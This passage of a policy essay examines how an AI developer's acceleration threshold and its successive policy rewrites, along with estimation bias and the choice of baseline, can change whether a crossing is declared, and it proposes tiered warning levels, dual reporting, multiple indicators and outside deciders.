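Only the verdict under the central rule changes, and an upward bias of just over 5% would be enough to change it. Starting from 1.97x, a bias of 1.5% would do the same, and MLPerf's review committee could waive an error that small.

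The downward bias would matter to a company that considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, even though it looks harmless in the table. Such a company should act at a 25% chance that the threshold has been crossed, and the bias would lead it not to. The two outer rules keep their verdicts here only because 1.9x is far from their trigger points. At 1.4x or 2.5x, a bias could change their verdicts just as easily. Every rule with a single trigger point has some range in which a small bias decides the outcome, and a company that knows the rule will know where that range is.

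### Early warning levels

Several lines with smaller consequences reduce what a company can gain from a small bias. The levels below are one possible scheme, with the same relative uncertainty as in the example:

| Chance that acceleration exceeds 2x | Central estimate at that point | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.44x | Monthly estimates, preservation of old models and transcripts |
| 25% | 1.75x | Outside review with full access, logging of all critical work |
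| 50% | 2x | All the safeguards for the threshold, and a complete safety case |

An estimate of 1.9x is at the middle level. A 10% downward bias would move it to the lowest level and a 10% upward bias to the highest, so either error would change the outcome by one level rather than completely. The lower levels also give a company time to prepare. A company whose estimate rose from 1.5x to 1.9x in six weeks, as in the autumn estimates, would have little time to arrange an outside review if it waited until 2x to look for reviewers.

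Google has alert thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's policy had an earlier level, for automating entry-level research, from March 2025 until the policy was rewritten in February 2026. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. It left that sentence unchanged in July and added no such threshold. METR evidently regards the 2x threshold itself as an early warning, but Anthropic attaches some of its most demanding safeguards to it, which gives the company more reason to hesitate before declaring that the threshold has been crossed.

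### Three versions of one threshold

A company can also change a verdict by changing the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to revise any threshold they cross without harm, and argues that they should honour it anyway. Anthropic's changes in 2026 are a good test of the safeguards against such revisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Five weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced those dates with a comparison to "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also added the alternative test of whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. In July, version 3.4 required progress at double "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress"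 without significant AI contributions. It also required the trend to seem "likely to lead to" greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that the trend "could lead to" it.

To see what these edits do, imagine a company whose capability index rose by 8 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and by 12 points a year in its fastest extended stretch without AI. It now gains 18 points a year. The verdict depends on how fast it would be progressing today without AI:

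| Version | Required rate if the rate without AI would be 12 | Required rate if the rate without AI would be 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 16 (crossed) | 16 (crossed) |
| 3.1 | 24 (not crossed) | 12 (crossed) |
| 3.4 | 24 (not crossed) | 24 (not crossed) |

In the right-hand column, AI has tripled the company's pace, from 6 points to 18, and actual progress is 50% faster than ever before, but the company doesn't meet the acceleration condition under version 3.4. Anthropic had good reason to exclude a company whose progress is constant or slowing, but the new wording also excludes companies whose progress is clearly speeding up if their pace has not doubled.

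Version 3.4 also took effect at an unfortunate time, on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. Anthropic's own estimate was then just under 2x, and both July edits to the acceleration condition made it harder to meet. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, and not every edit that year favoured the company. The replacement test added in April can only make the threshold easier to meet.

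### Fixing the method in advance

Choosing the baseline and the statistical method before anyone knows the result helps protect against a biased conclusion. The choice of baseline can affect the conclusion more than anything a company does to its scores. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is an acceleration of 1.9x compared with the seven-month doubling time METR estimated for 2019 to 2025, but only 1.2x compared with the 131 days METR estimated for the period since 2023. Neither figure is precise because the task suites differ, but an analyst could defend either baseline and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

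Of these three versions, only 3.0 had fixed dates, and it shows the drawback of fixing them too early. Because the industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, a company could have matched two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year with hardly any help from AI, so Anthropic had a good reason to replace that baseline. The counterfactual rate in version 3.1 was closer to what the company cared about, but nobody can observe it, so whoever estimates it has a lot of influence over the verdict.

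A better rule would let a company correct its threshold but not benefit from the correction immediately. For a year after any change, the company could report its verdict under both the old and new wording, and apply whichever called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to publish three verdicts in August, and readers could have seen whether the edits made any difference. A company would have to keep using a bad definition for a year, but that seems acceptable if the only consequence is extra caution.

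### Logs and multiple indicators

Anthropic already keeps a public record of its changes and publishes marked-up copies of many versions, which is how outsiders can compare the wordings. The August report also has a section on the July change. But the descriptions in the record are less reliable than the texts. In its online log, Anthropic called the April revision one of two "minor updates" and mentioned only the clarification about the pace of progress, not the removal of the 2018–2024 baseline. In the changelog inside the policy, Anthropic described the same revision as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes". A useful log would show the old and new wording side by side and state whether the change would alter the verdict on the company's latest estimate.

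The log should cover the consequences of a crossing as well as its definition, because a company that weakens the consequences has less need to move the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. Anthropic made that commitment conditional in version 3.0.

Using several indicators makes it harder to change a verdict through one of them. If a company takes the geometric mean of three estimates and one of them is 10% too high, the result is only about 3% too high, which would not move 1.9x past 2x. The company also has to decide in advance how many indicators must agree. Suppose that each of three independent indicators has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a crossing and a 30% chance of missing a real one:

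| Indicators that must show a crossing | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 3% |
| Two of three | 3% | 22% |
| All three | 0.1% | 66% |

Few indicators in this field are fully independent of each other. A capability index and a time horizon both depend mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so progress in programming would raise both. Records of researchers' time and measurements of compute efficiency would add more independent information. METR can measure time horizons on public models without a company's permission, but these measurements miss whatever the company has not released.

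### Who decides

These safeguards do little if the company can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the risk assessments and propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also makes what Anthropic calls "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already create.

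Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

METR's staff can estimate the chance that acceleration exceeds 2x, although Brinsa reports that even they were not unanimous about the pace. But they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms the public should accept to avoid one miss. A legislature or regulator is better placed to make that choice about acceptable risk, as governments already do for aircraft and medicines. It could set the trigger in advance, for example at a 25% chance of exceeding 2x, and an evaluator that the company did not choose could then estimate the chance. The company could still dispute the estimate in public, but it would have to apply the safeguards in the meantime.
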